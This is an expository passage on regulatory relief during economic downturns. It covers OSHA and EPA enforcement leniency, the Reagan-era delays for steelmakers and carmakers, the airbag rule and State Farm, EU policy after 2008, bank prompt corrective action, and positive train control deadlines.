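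Still, ordinary leniency in a recession would have a smaller effect than 15 to 20 percent, because the shutdown removed nearly every federal inspector at once, although state agencies stayed open. Even if the entire drop from 65 to 57 percent in the OSHA example came from inspectors overlooking violations, a violator's expected fine would fall by only about 12 percent. But the shutdown is a cleaner test than the EPA's temporary relaxation of enforcement in 2020, which coincided with the pandemic.

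The harm from leniency can also be hard to see. According to Legal Planet, US pollution has generally kept falling during two decades of weaker enforcement. Better equipment or the closure of old plants can lower pollution even while the remaining plants comply less, so the decline doesn't mean that inspections had no value.

Studies comparing state and federal enforcement of workplace safety conflict. Morantz's *Construction Site Regulation and OSHA Decentralization* found that state inspectors seemed to enforce construction rules less strictly, and that repeat inspections significantly reduced later violations only where federal inspectors were in charge. But Bradbury's *Regulatory Federalism and Workplace Safety* (2006) found fewer workplace deaths in states that ran their own programs between 1981 and 1995. Bradbury's result means that a lower count of recorded violations isn't enough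 to show that workers are in more danger. It doesn't show that leniency is harmless, because states choose whether to run a program, and those that do may differ in other ways.

### Firms that are short of money

A downturn can make workplaces more dangerous even if inspectors don't change their behavior. Safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits come later. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers, and federal investigators partly blamed a cost-cutting decision not to replace a worn valve.

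Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records from individual US workplaces with their owners' financial accounts for 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by a typical amount relative to its assets, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6 percent higher the following year. Injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day rose by 6.5 percent, so the result isn't limited to minor accidents. Cohn and Wardlaw note that these effects are larger than earlier estimates of how much an OSHA inspection with a fine changes injury rates.

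Debt might be a sign of some other problem, such as bad management, so Cohn and Wardlaw looked at three events that changed some companies' cash but not others': a 2004 tax break on profits brought home from abroad, the start of the financial crisis in 2007 and 2008, and large swings in oil prices. Together, the estimates imply that a typical rise in cash flow lowers a company's injury rate by roughly 8 to 12 percent. A company's exposure to one event was almost unrelated to its exposure to the others, so one hidden flaw is unlikely to explain all three results. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) similarly found that workers' safety suffered when a company broke the terms of a loan and its lenders gained the power to press for cost cuts.

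Cohn and Wardlaw also had to account for an older study by Filer and Golbe, which found that firms with more debt had fewer OSHA violations. That study was small and counted violations, not injuries. A company short of cash may cut training or supervision in ways that hurt workers without breaking a specific rule. If so, an inspector could find fewer violations at a workplace that had become more dangerous.

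### Are quiet workplaces simply safer?

The main alternative explanation to leniency is that workplaces commit fewer violations in a slump, so inspectors find fewer. A factory with few orders can slow its machines and has time to train workers.

Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, tested this in US metal mines, using three decades of world prices for 16 metals. No single mine has much control over those prices, so they provide a good measure of outside changes in demand. In their model, the effect of the price p on accidents A is

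dA/dp = A_q·(dq/dp) + A_T·(dT/dq)·(dq/dp) + A_E·(dE/dp)

where q is output, T is safety training and E is safety equipment. A_q, A_T and A_E measure how accidents change with each of them. A higher price leads a mine to produce more and train less, and both cause accidents. It also makes equipment easier to afford, which prevents them. The theory can't settle which effect is larger.

When metal prices rose, the effects of higher output and less training outweighed any safety improvements. A 1 percent rise in a metal's price led to 0.15 percent more injuries per full-time worker and 0.13 percent more safety violations. If the relationship holds in reverse, a 20 percent fall in price would cut both by about 3 percent, even if inspectors were no more lenient.

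Charles and colleagues also separated the effect of money from that of workload. They looked at mines whose parent companies owned other mines producing different metals. When the price of the other metal rose, the parent company had more cash to share, but the first mine had no reason to work faster, and its injuries fell. This agrees with Cohn and Wardlaw, and it helps explain why Boone and van Ours found almost no link between unemployment and fatal accidents. A slump reduces both the pressure to produce and the money for safety, and the two effects may roughly cancel.

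Safer workplaces could therefore account for some of the drop in OSHA violations, but probably not all of it. The fall from 65 to 57 percent is a 12 percent reduction. By the mining study's estimates, a metal's price would have to fall by well over half to reduce violations that much. The comparison is crude, because other industries may respond more strongly and the mining study counts violations differently. Better evidence is that the gap between state and federal inspectors widened as unemployment rose, even though slower production should reduce violations for both. The officials' comments to Scholz and Wei also suggest some leniency.

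The steel studies count regulators' actions, so cleaner plants alone can't explain the decline. But inspectors have less reason to visit an idle furnace. Deily and Gray adjusted for each plant's usual emissions, which would not show that a furnace had stopped for a year. Some of the apparent leniency toward failing plants may therefore have been a sensible use of inspectors' time.

The mining results also suggest that leniency does more harm once demand recovers and workplaces speed up again. According to Gray and Deily, earlier research on OSHA found that an inspection reduces injuries for up to three years. Skipping an inspection in the last year of a slump could therefore lead to injuries well into the recovery.

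## Are rules repealed in a slump, or delayed and waived?

A government can ease a rule openly, rather than through lenient inspections, by repealing it, postponing it, waiving it or dropping it before it takes effect. Masur and Posner's argument supports postponement, because firms that have already paid to comply gain little from a repeal.

Companies that have already complied with a rule sometimes defend it. Textile companies fought OSHA's limits on cotton dust, which damages workers' lungs, up to the Supreme Court. But when the Reagan administration reopened the rule, the largest companies had already complied, and they joined the unions in asking to keep it, according to Viscusi, DeMuth and Burnley (1994), in *Health and Safety Regulation*. If other industries behave this way, slumps should mostly affect rules that firms haven't yet paid to comply with.

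### More time for steelmakers, 1981

In the late 1970s, American steelmakers were losing sales to imports and had until December 1982 to meet Clean Air Act limits. A committee of government, company and union representatives estimated that the industry would be short by $1.7 billion to $2 billion a year between 1980 and 1984. It recommended letting companies postpone pollution controls for up to three years and spend the money on modern plants instead.

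Congress did this in the *Steel Industry Compliance Extension Act of 1981*, which extended the deadline to December 1985 at the latest for companies that met its conditions. A company had to invest the money it delayed spending on compliance in its steel operations within two years. It also had to accept a court decree that put all its plants on a compliance schedule, with fines for missing it. Companies violating an earlier decree in more than a trivial way were not eligible. States could still enforce their own air rules.

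The bill came out of an agreement between the steel industry, environmental groups and the steelworkers' union, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Easing of clean-air rules pushed for steel industry*. The House approved the final version 412 to 4, according to Voteview's *97th Congress > House > Vote 101*. President Reagan signed it in July 1981, the last month of an expansion by NBER's dates, so the relief was a response to the industry's distress, not to a recession.

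The recession that followed spoiled the plan. Industry leaders had predicted the law would lead to $500 million to $700 million of extra investment, but GAO's *The Steel Industry Compliance Extension Act Brought About Some Modernization* (1984), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the companies committed only $49 million. Ten companies had applied, with plans worth $828 million. Four, whose plans made up $587 million of that total, dropped out or were rejected because they had violated earlier decrees. A fifth withdrew because of the economy. U.S. Steel took part but cut its plans from $195 million to less than $14 million, partly because it had overestimated how much pollution spending it could postpone.

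An industry representative told GAO that many companies never applied for the extension because they couldn't afford to put the money from postponed spending into new plants. This supports Masur and Posner's doubt that firms with weak sales will invest what they save. The extension was most useful to companies that still had money, rather than those in the most trouble.

In return, the EPA got companies in a hurry for approval to accept controls on plants that no decree had covered before. U.S. Steel also agreed to share a method of controlling blast furnace emissions that cost about $1 million per installation, compared with about $6 million for older methods. Two competitors expected the method to save them a combined $9.8 million.

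### Relief for carmakers, 1981

The carmakers got a much broader package with fewer conditions. American car companies lost $4.3 billion in 1980, and about 500,000 people in car-making and related industries were out of work, according to Reagan's *Statement on Assistance for the Domestic Automobile Industry* (1981). In April 1981 the administration said it would relax or eliminate 34 pollution and safety rules, as The Michigan Daily's *Auto rules relaxed to aid industry* (1981) reported. It expected the changes to save companies and consumers more than $9 billion over five years.

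President Carter had tried something similar during the 1980 recession. His economists drew up a relief package, but the heads of the EPA and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, opposed most of it. The main measure that survived was a weaker emissions rule for cars at high altitude, worth $500 million over three years. The car industry was in similar trouble a few months later, but Reagan had appointed agency heads who wanted to deregulate. The slump led both presidents to consider relief, but how much the industry got depended on who was president.

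Viscusi and colleagues also doubt that regulation caused the industry's problems. The cost of emission controls rose from $559 per car in 1979 to $1,551 in 1981, but earlier jumps in regulatory costs didn't coincide with the industry's decline. Expensive fuel, which sent buyers to smaller cars, mattered more. Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, thought the package was disguised protectionism.

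By mid-1983 the administration had delayed pollution limits for car paint shops until 1983, cut back emissions tests on assembly lines, and revoked standards for speedometers and drivers' field of view. It had also dropped proposals for low-tire-pressure warnings and for safer batteries and truck wheel rims. But it had failed to get Congress to change several emission limits in the Clean Air Act, which it could not change on its own.

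Viscusi and colleagues conclude that the package mainly delayed costs and left the long-term structure of car regulation unchanged. That is fair for the most expensive rules, but some smaller changes lasted. In 1982 NHTSA lowered the speed at which bumpers must resist damage from 5 miles per hour to 2.5, and it has never restored the old standard. Bumper rules mostly prevent repair bills, so the harm to drivers was mainly financial. Tire-pressure warnings became compulsory on all new cars only in September 2007, after a series of fatal tire failures led Congress to require them.

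### The airbag rule and the Supreme Court

The most important safety rule in the package required carmakers to install either airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically. These are called "passive restraints" because they protect people in a crash without their having to do anything. NHTSA had adopted the rule in 1977, and it was due to apply to large cars from the 1982 model year and to all cars by 1984. In 1980 the agency still expected the rule to save 9,000 lives a year once every car had the equipment.

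In February 1981 the new transportation secretary reopened the rulemaking, citing the industry's difficulties. Two months later NHTSA delayed the rule by a year, and in October, during a recession, it cancelled the rule. By then it gave a different reason. Carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent of new cars, and owners could easily detach most of these belts and leave them detached. NHTSA said it could no longer be confident that the rule would get many more people to wear belts, and that it might therefore waste about $1 billion.

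Insurance companies sued and won. Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, wrote that an agency must explain cancelling a rule as carefully as it would explain issuing one. NHTSA had not explained why it didn't simply require airbags, which it still believed were effective. All nine justices agreed on that point.

Five justices also rejected the agency's reasoning on belts. An ordinary belt protects people only if they buckle it on every trip, whereas an automatic belt keeps working until someone disconnects it. People who did nothing would therefore stay protected, which NHTSA had not considered. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the other four, thought the agency's explanation was adequate. He attributed its change of position to the election of a president from another party and saw nothing wrong with that.

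After the ruling, agencies could still cancel rules in hard times, but they had to give reasons that fit the evidence. An industry's troubles are not evidence about whether a seat belt works. White also wrote that changed circumstances could justify stricter rules as easily as looser ones.

In July 1984, NHTSA issued a new rule that phased in passive restraints from the 1987 model year and required them in all new cars from September 1989, six years later than originally planned. The requirement would lapse if states with two thirds of the population made people wear seat belts. Carmakers paid for a campaign to pass such laws. Many states passed them, but not enough of the laws met the federal conditions, so the requirement took effect.

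Carmakers eventually installed better safety equipment than they had planned in 1981. According to *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005), airbags beat automatic belts because customers thought airbags were safer, and by the early 1990s driver airbags were helping to sell cars.

### The 1992 moratorium

In January 1992 President George H. W. Bush told agencies to stop issuing most new rules for 90 days and to look for existing ones that were holding back growth. He extended the freeze in April. The recession had ended ten months before the freeze began, but unemployment was above 7 percent and still rising, and Bush was running for re-election. The freeze exempted rules with a deadline set by Congress or a court and rules addressing immediate dangers to health or safety.

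That exemption left the White House little power over the rules Congress cared about most. In March, Bush (1992) promised in *Statement on Air Pollution Regulatory Relief* to protect jobs by cutting regulatory costs for car companies. That spring the EPA refused to make carmakers install canisters that catch gasoline vapor during refueling, saying the canisters might cause fires. The Reagan administration had turned down similar controls in April 1981. But Congress had ordered the EPA in 1990 to require them, and in January 1993 a federal appeals court told the agency to obey. The EPA issued the rule in 1994, and the canisters began to appear in 1998 models.

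The freeze ended when President Clinton took office. It delayed many rules by up to a year, but because it targeted rules that were still being written, it is hard to tell how many of them agencies weakened or quietly abandoned during it.

### The ozone standard, 2011

Ozone near the ground forms smog and worsens asthma and other lung diseases. In 2008 the EPA set the limit at 75 parts per billion, looser than its own scientific advisers recommended. The Obama administration's EPA proposed a limit between 60 and 70 and settled on 70. Business groups lobbied hard against the proposal, citing the agency's estimate that it could cost $19 billion to $90 billion a year, depending on the level chosen.

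In September 2011, with unemployment at 9 percent, President Obama asked the EPA to withdraw the proposal. As Masur and Posner recount, the White House said it supported stricter standards but thought it unwise to press ahead during a weak recovery. It promised to return to the issue in 2013.

The EPA set the limit at 70 on October 1, 2015, four years after it had first been ready to. That was the deadline a federal court had given it to decide, after environmental groups sued over the delay. Unemployment had fallen to 5 percent by then, so the EPA also seems to have kept a promise to act once the economy recovered, though it did so under a court order.

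### Europe after 2008

The European Union is a useful case because its recession lasted longer than the American one and its environmental laws are harder to change quickly. Political scientists Charlotte Burns, Paul Tobin and co-authors have studied whether governments there dismantled environmental policy after the financial crisis. They distinguish the number of policies in force from the strictness and scope of each one, since a government can weaken a law without repealing it. They also compare how ambitious new proposals were before and after the crisis.

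*EU environmental policy in times of crisis* (Burns, Eckersley and Tobin, 2020) found little outright dismantling of environmental policy. The clearer change was that the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, became less ambitious in its proposals. A study that counted only repeals would therefore find that the crisis had almost no effect.

The EU's recycling targets, for example, became less ambitious. In July 2014 the Commission proposed that member states recycle 70 percent of household and similar waste by 2030. A new Commission took office that November and soon withdrew the proposal, promising a better one. A year later it proposed 65 percent instead, and the final law of 2018 moved the deadline to 2035. The change of leadership probably mattered as much as the weak economy.

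Carmakers, meanwhile, got a delay. The Commission had proposed in 2007 that new cars should emit no more than 130 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometer on average by 2012. In December 2008, as car sales collapsed, EU governments and the European Parliament agreed to phase the limit in and apply it fully only from 2015. New cars met it on average in 2013. Either the industry had needed less time than it asked for, or the slump had made compliance easier by pushing buyers toward smaller cars. (Emissions on the road were also well above those in official tests.)

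### The EPA's waiver and the recovery order, 2020

When the pandemic closed much of the American economy in March 2020, the American Petroleum Institute asked the EPA for temporary relief from duties such as record-keeping and non-essential inspections. On March 26 the agency announced that it did not expect to fine companies for missing routine monitoring, testing and reporting if the pandemic was the cause. Companies had to keep records explaining why they had missed these duties. The policy applied from March 13 and at first had no end date.

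The waiver left pollution limits in force, but critics said a limit means little if nobody has to measure emissions. Defenders pointed out that laboratories had closed and staff could not safely travel. Nine states sued in May. The EPA ended the policy on August 31, less than six months after it began.

President Trump's order of May 19, 2020, went much further on paper. He told agencies to look for rules that might hold back the recovery and consider waiving, changing or repealing them. He also asked which temporary pandemic relief should become permanent. The recession was already over by NBER's dates, though unemployment was still about 13 percent. The order itself repealed nothing, and agencies still had to follow the usual process to repeal a rule. President Biden revoked the order in February 2021. Most of the quick changes were temporary, as was the relief for banks in 2020.

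Did the EPA's waiver do any harm? Claudia Persico and Kathryn Johnson tried to find out in a 2020 working paper, *Deregulation in a Time of Pandemic*. They compared counties that had many factories and other sites on the EPA's register of toxic releases with counties that had few. Their estimate is

(change in pollution where there are many sites) − (change where there are few)

from before the waiver to after it. If the shutdown reduced traffic equally in both groups, subtracting one change from the other removes its effect, and what remains is the effect of the waiver on industrial pollution.

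Pollution rose 11.8 percent in the counties with many sites relative to the others. Persico and Johnson associate that increase with 53 percent more COVID-19 cases and 10.6 percent more deaths.

The pollution estimate is plausible, and somewhat smaller than the rise around coal plants during the federal shutdown of 2018–2019. The health estimates are much harder to believe. Counties with many factories may have had more people working in person, reopened sooner or tested more, any of which could have raised recorded cases in the same weeks. A 53 percent rise in infections is also a very large effect for a modest change in air quality. The waiver probably made the air somewhat dirtier near industrial sites, but its effect on COVID-19 is uncertain.

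### Do slumps mostly postpone rules?

The table sorts the main episodes by method.

| Episode | Method | Time lost | What brought the rule back |
|---|---|---|---|
| US steel air deadlines, 1981 | Delay | Up to 3 years | End date in the law |
| US airbags or automatic belts, 1981 | Repeal | 6 years | Supreme Court |
| US tire-pressure warnings, 1981 | Withdrawn proposal | 26 years | Congress, after fatal accidents |
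| US bumper strength, 1982 | Partial repeal | Permanent so far | – |
| US moratorium, 1992 | Delay | Up to a year | New president |
| US refueling vapor, 1992 | Withdrawn proposal | About 2 years | Appeals court |
| EU carbon dioxide limit for cars, 2008 | Delay | Up to 3 years | End date in the law |
| US ozone standard, 2011 | Withdrawn proposal | 4 years | EPA, under a court deadline |
| EU recycling targets, 2014 | Withdrawn proposal | 1 year, then a weaker target | New proposal |
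| US pollution monitoring, 2020 | Waiver | Under 6 months | EPA |

Most of these rules did return, so the claim that slumps mainly postpone rules is roughly right. The Reagan administration's first freeze on regulation also supports it. In early 1981 the White House suspended 172 rules that the Carter administration had proposed or issued in its last days, then approved 112 of them unchanged and withdrew only 18.

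But as the last column shows, economic recovery alone restored almost none of the rules. They came back because a law contained an end date, a court intervened, or an accident embarrassed Congress. A slump is therefore a poor guide to how long relief will last, and a proposal that no court or deadline protects can disappear for decades.

The table probably also makes postponement look more common than it is. Its cases are well known, several of them because somebody sued to get the rule back. When an agency drops a little-known draft, nobody records it as a rollback. Delays are also common in good times. Officials postponed or suspended passive restraints twice in the 1970s for reasons largely unrelated to a recession, and agencies often miss legal deadlines when the economy is growing.

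Temporary relief can also weaken the agency that grants it. NHTSA had 874 permanent staff in 1980, 640 in 1985 and only 652 in 1989, after years of economic growth. Mashaw and Harfst argue in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* that by the mid-1980s NHTSA had largely given up writing new safety standards and turned to recalling defective cars instead. Defeats in court began this shift, but the relief programs reinforced it, and Congress had to push the agency back toward rulemaking from 1991. The EPA recovered much faster. It proposed three to five major rules a year in the early 1980s, and later in the decade it proposed about 20 a year.

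### What postponement costs

A delay costs whatever harm the rule would have prevented in the meantime. For passive restraints, we can estimate this from NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1984). Under the 1977 plan, every new car would have had the equipment from the 1984 model year. Under the 1984 rule, the shares were 10 percent in 1987, 25 percent in 1988, 40 percent in 1989 and 100 percent from 1990. The number of full model years lost is therefore

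6 − (0.10 + 0.25 + 0.40) = 5.25

Multiplying this by the lives saved over the lifetime of one model year's cars gives the number of lives lost to the delay. That number leaves out the larger cars that should have had the equipment earlier.

| Equipment | Lives saved per model year | Lives lost to the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic belts, 20% of people use them | 520–980 | 2,700–5,100 |
| Automatic belts, 40% use them | 2,320–3,590 | 12,200–18,800 |
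| Automatic belts, 70% use them | 5,030–7,510 | 26,400–39,400 |
| Airbags, without belts | 3,780–8,630 | 19,800–45,300 |

The estimates in the lower rows are almost certainly too high. In 1981 carmakers were planning detachable belts, not airbags, and many owners would have disconnected them. The forecasts for airbags were also optimistic. NHTSA later estimated that frontal airbags saved about 2,400 lives a year between 2010 and 2014, when most cars had them, though by then far more people were wearing seat belts. A list of regulations in Viscusi and colleagues gives a figure of 1,850 lives saved a year for the 1984 rule, which would mean the delay led to about 9,700 deaths.

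Several thousand deaths is therefore a reasonable estimate. According to the same list, the rule cost about $300,000 per life saved, while wage studies suggested that typical blue-collar workers valued a life at about $3 million. By that standard, the lives lost to the delay were worth about ten times the money it saved.

Seat belt laws may have offset some of that loss. The dispute over passive restraints gave carmakers a reason to support these laws, and NHTSA estimated that laws covering two thirds of the population would save between 1,900 and 5,030 lives a year. If the delay brought the laws forward by even a year or two, the net loss was considerably smaller. But nobody planned this in 1981, and postponing a rule won't usually produce a substitute.

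The ozone delay was less harmful but still significant. In 2015 the EPA estimated that the new limit would prevent 320 to 660 early deaths a year outside California by 2025. If the 2011 decision delayed those benefits by four years, it led to roughly 1,300 to 2,600 early deaths. The figure could be lower, because other rules were already reducing the same pollution.

Delays also tend to grow. In April 1981 NHTSA postponed its passive restraint rule by one year. By October 1982, after it had cancelled the rule and carmakers had stopped preparing, the agency told a court that carmakers could not comply before September 1985. A short pause can become a delay of several years if firms expect the rule to disappear and cancel equipment orders.

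Viscusi and colleagues think the delay for car paint shops greatly reduced the eventual cost of compliance, because companies had longer to switch to new technology. Extra time is more useful when firms are sure the rule will take effect. A company that bets on repeal may not use the time to prepare, and it can ask for another extension when the new deadline arrives. The fixed dates, court decrees and fines in the steel law were meant to make firms sure they would have to comply.

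## Statutory duties, deadlines and sunset clauses

How easily officials can ease a safety rule in a downturn depends partly on how the legislature wrote the underlying law. An agency can usually rewrite its own rules, but only a new law can remove a duty set by statute. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled the airbag rule without Congress, though the Supreme Court overturned that decision in *State Farm*. The administration needed Congress to loosen the Clean Air Act's emission limits for cars, and Congress did not agree.

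### Duties on firms and orders to agencies

| What Congress wrote | How a government can avoid it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A duty on firms, including the numbers | Pass a new law, or stop enforcing the old one | Clean Air Act limits for cars |
| An order to an agency to write a rule | Miss the deadline until a court steps in | Canisters for gasoline vapor, 1992 |
| A power to write rules | Withdraw the rule, or never issue one | Airbags or automatic belts, 1981 |

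A law that orders an agency to write rules is much weaker than one that puts a duty on firms. Yale law professor Romano reports in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* that regulators had missed 104 of the Dodd-Frank Act's rulemaking deadlines by its first anniversary. Romano thinks legislators like ordering agencies to write rules because they can take credit for acting in a crisis and blame the agency if the policy fails.

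A statute that requires an agency to issue a rule can bring the rule back after Congress overturns it. The Congressional Review Act lets Congress overturn agency rules, but it doesn't apply to statutes. In February 2017 Congress used it to overturn a rule that made oil and mining companies disclose their payments to governments. Dodd-Frank still required the SEC to have such a rule, so the SEC issued a weaker version in December 2020.

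Congress can also specify what happens if the agency does nothing. In 1984 it ordered the EPA to set treatment standards for hazardous waste and banned waste without a standard from landfills after May 1990. Lawyers call this kind of clause a hammer. Companies that might otherwise have lobbied for delay needed the standards on time, and the EPA finished the last main set on the day of the deadline.

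Putting a duty in a statute doesn't protect it completely, because regulators can weaken it considerably by interpreting it loosely. The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 barred ordinary banks from underwriting securities, and Congress did not repeal that ban until 1999. But Coffee points out that the Federal Reserve had been loosening many of the Act's restrictions since the 1980s.

The main argument against detailed statutes is that Congress makes mistakes and is slow to correct them. Romano's example is the Sarbanes-Oxley requirement that auditors check a company's internal controls, which proved very expensive for small companies. Congress took eight years to exempt even the smallest. Leaving the details to an agency should make such errors easier to fix, but it also makes the rule easier for companies to attack in court. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's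 reading of an unclear statute, so a rule based on a vague grant of power is now easier to overturn.

### Clauses against backsliding

Some US laws let an agency tighten a standard but not loosen it. Under the Clean Water Act, a factory's renewed permit generally can't allow more pollution than the old one. Under the Safe Drinking Water Act, a revised standard must protect health at least as well as the standard it replaces. If the EPA relaxes a national air quality standard, the Clean Air Act requires places that had not yet met the old standard to keep controls at least as strict as before.

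The clearest test involved federal energy efficiency law, which has a similar clause. In January 2001, just before leaving office, the Clinton administration required new central air conditioners to be 30 percent more efficient. The Bush administration cut the increase to 20 percent. A federal appeals court ruled in 2004 that the Energy Department had no power to do this, and the stricter standard took effect in 2006. The government lost *State Farm* because it had explained its decision badly, and it might have won with a better explanation, but no explanation could have made the weaker air conditioner standard legal.

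Agencies look for ways around these clauses. In 2025 the EPA wanted to drop drinking water limits for several PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. It asked a federal appeals court to strike the limits down, arguing that the agency had made procedural errors when it issued them. If a court voids a standard, the agency can argue that it did not weaken the standard. The EPA also planned to give water suppliers two more years to meet the limits it was keeping.

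Even when an anti-backsliding clause works, it protects mistaken standards as well as good ones. A regulator who knows that a limit can never be loosened may also set a more lenient limit at the start. The Clean Water Act reduces the first problem by allowing exceptions for technical mistakes and new information. But a government under pressure can argue that an exception applies, and none of these clauses ensures that factories are inspected.

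### Suits by citizens

Citizen suits partly fill that gap. The Clean Air Act of 1970 let any person sue a polluter for violating it, or sue the EPA for failing to do something the act requires, and Congress included similar provisions in most later federal environmental laws. The person must usually give 60 days' notice and can't sue the polluter if the government is already pursuing the case diligently. A judge can order the losing side to pay the winner's legal costs, which makes these suits affordable for small groups.

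The best evidence that citizen suits can replace missing inspectors comes from the early 1980s. Federal enforcement of the Clean Water Act dropped sharply after Reagan took office, and from 1982 environmental groups responded by filing many suits against factories. They could prove their cases cheaply because the act required factories to publish reports of what they discharged. Suits against the EPA instead force it to meet its deadlines, as happened with the 2015 ozone standard.

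Courts can order the EPA to issue an overdue rule, but they will rarely order it to prosecute a particular company. Private suits against polluters are slow and depend on records. Two environmental groups sued ExxonMobil in 2010 over illegal emissions from its complex in Baytown, Texas, and a federal appeals court did not finally uphold the $14.25 million fine until December 2024. When the EPA excused companies from routine monitoring in 2020, it also removed the evidence that a private group would need in court.

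Workplace safety law has no equivalent. A worker can complain to OSHA but can't sue an employer for violating the Occupational Safety and Health Act, so if a state inspector overlooks a violation because jobs are scarce, nobody else can enforce the rule.

### Prompt corrective action

After the savings and loan disaster, Congress tried to take away supervisors' freedom to wait. A 1991 law sorts banks into five categories by their capital and tells supervisors what to do in each, a system called prompt corrective action. The table shows the main thresholds during the 2008 crisis, as GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) describes them. (Banks also had to meet two other capital ratios, and risk-weighted assets count safe assets for less than risky ones.)

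| Category | Capital | What supervisors must do |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | At least 10% of risk-weighted assets | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalized | At least 8% | Nothing drastic |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Make the bank file a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Impose stronger measures, such as a forced sale of shares or new managers |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | Generally close the bank within 90 days |

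The law lets supervisors keep a critically undercapitalized bank open only if its main regulator and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) both agree and write down why this would cost the insurance fund less than closing it.

The system was little used until 2007. Between 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into the bottom three categories. Of these, 270 failed, 223 were still in trouble at the end of the period, 46 closed or merged at little or no cost to the insurance fund, and only 30 recovered. Every failure cost the fund money, and the median loss was 27.7 percent of the bank's assets.

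Another 25 banks failed so quickly that they never entered prompt corrective action, and their median loss was 29.1 percent. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that the process lowered losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

That comparison is weak evidence on whether the 1991 law reduced forbearance, though, because supervisors worked under the law in all 295 cases. The law may also have mainly affected banks that raised new capital to avoid the process and so never appeared in the data. A rough comparison with the 1980s is more favorable to the law. Insolvent savings and loans stayed open for years then, whereas nearly half of the banks that failed after 2006 had been undercapitalized for two quarters or less.

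The size of the losses shows that reported capital reached the trigger only after the money was gone. A bank with equity of 2 percent has debts equal to 98 percent of its assets, so on paper it can pay everyone. If closing it costs the fund 27.7 percent of its assets, those assets brought in only about 70 percent of their recorded value. Some of that gap is the cost of a hurried sale, but much of it must be losses that the bank had not yet recorded.

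Supervisors usually knew about the problems earlier. GAO found that more than 80 percent of the failed banks had been on a watch list, on average for more than a year before they failed. The law allowed supervisors to act on bad management or risky loans before capital fell but did not require them to. In many cases they took no enforcement action, or acted only in the last days before the bank failed or hit the capital trigger. The Federal Reserve OIG (2011), the central bank's internal watchdog, also judged that regulators had applied the law's mandatory part properly, but that its reliance on capital had limited its effect. Forbearance seems to have continued mainly where the law let supervisors choose whether to act.

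Officials can also keep a fixed trigger but change how they measure whether it has been met. In May 2008 a federal regulator let IndyMac, a large California mortgage lender, count $18 million it had received that month as capital it had held in March, which kept the lender in the top capital category. IndyMac failed in July and cost the deposit insurance fund more than $10 billion.

GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers that would force them to act earlier, and 23 of the 29 experts it surveyed wanted some change to the system. The same weakness reappeared when Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023. The bank's reported capital was well above the minimum until days before it failed, because the rules let it leave out large bond losses. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) again called on regulators to fix how they escalate concerns.

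### When the deadline arrives and the industry isn't ready

In September 2008 a commuter train in Los Angeles passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The next month Congress required railroads to install positive train control, which automatically slows or stops a train if the driver makes a dangerous mistake. Federal crash investigators had recommended this technology since 1969. The statute set a deadline of December 31, 2015.

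By September 2015, 20 of the 29 railroads interviewed for GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015) expected to finish between one and five years late. Some of the reasons were hard to dispute. The system needed more than 20 major components, many of them new, and only a few suppliers made them. Railroads also run trains on each other's tracks, so their equipment has to work together. One large freight railroad had to account for 260 other companies that used its lines.

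But the Federal Railroad Administration had also supervised the railroads poorly. The annual reports it received from them didn't contain enough detail to show which ones were falling behind, and it didn't fine any for missing milestones until 2017.

A bill to extend the deadline for installing train control stalled after an Amtrak train derailed in Philadelphia in May 2015 and killed eight people, according to Metro Magazine's *GAO rail operators years behind schedule implementing PTC* (2015). Investigators said train control would have prevented the crash. The railroads then warned that they would stop running trains on unequipped lines once the deadline passed, to avoid the legal consequences (Progressive Railroading, 2015). Norfolk Southern (2015) had already told customers that it would stop carrying certain toxic chemicals. Congress gave in that October and moved the deadline to the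 end of 2018.

A simple inequality helps explain why. Suppose that stopping all rail traffic would cost the public S, that a share u of traffic runs on unequipped lines, and that extending the deadline would cause expected harm D from accidents. Legislators will keep the deadline only if

D > u·S

Each railroad that falls behind raises u and makes an extension more likely for all railroads. A company that was late on its own would have had a weak case for an extension, but Congress was very likely to grant one when the whole industry was late. This would have been true in any economy, and the US economy was growing in 2015.

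The new law gave individual companies better incentives. A railroad could get two more years, until the end of 2020, only if it had installed all its equipment, acquired its radio frequencies and begun advanced testing by the end of 2018. The regulator had to approve any request that met the conditions. Reyes (2018), in *Oversight of Positive Train Control Implementation in the United States*, put the cost to the industry at more than $14 billion, and annual upkeep at 15 to 20 percent of that. The recommended fine was $16,000 for each late section of track, but the regulator could charge it daily, or about $5.8 million a year per section.

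Nearly all the railroads used the extra two years, and the system was running on every required line by the last days of December 2020. The final deadline therefore held in a recession year, although the first had failed during an expansion. By then the railroads had bought the equipment and had little to gain from another delay. The extension still left some lines without working train control for longer. On one of them, near DuPont, Washington, an Amtrak train took a bend at more than twice the speed limit in December 2017, killing three people.

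The Boeing 737 MAX case involved a company in distress. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and in December 2020 Congress passed a law to tighten aircraft certification. Under that law, from December 27, 2022, the FAA could certify a new airliner only if its cockpit had a modern alerting system that ranks warnings by urgency. The 737's alerting system is an older design. Boeing expected to have the last two versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, certified before the deadline, but the work ran late. In July 2022 its chief executive said the company might cancel the MAX 10.

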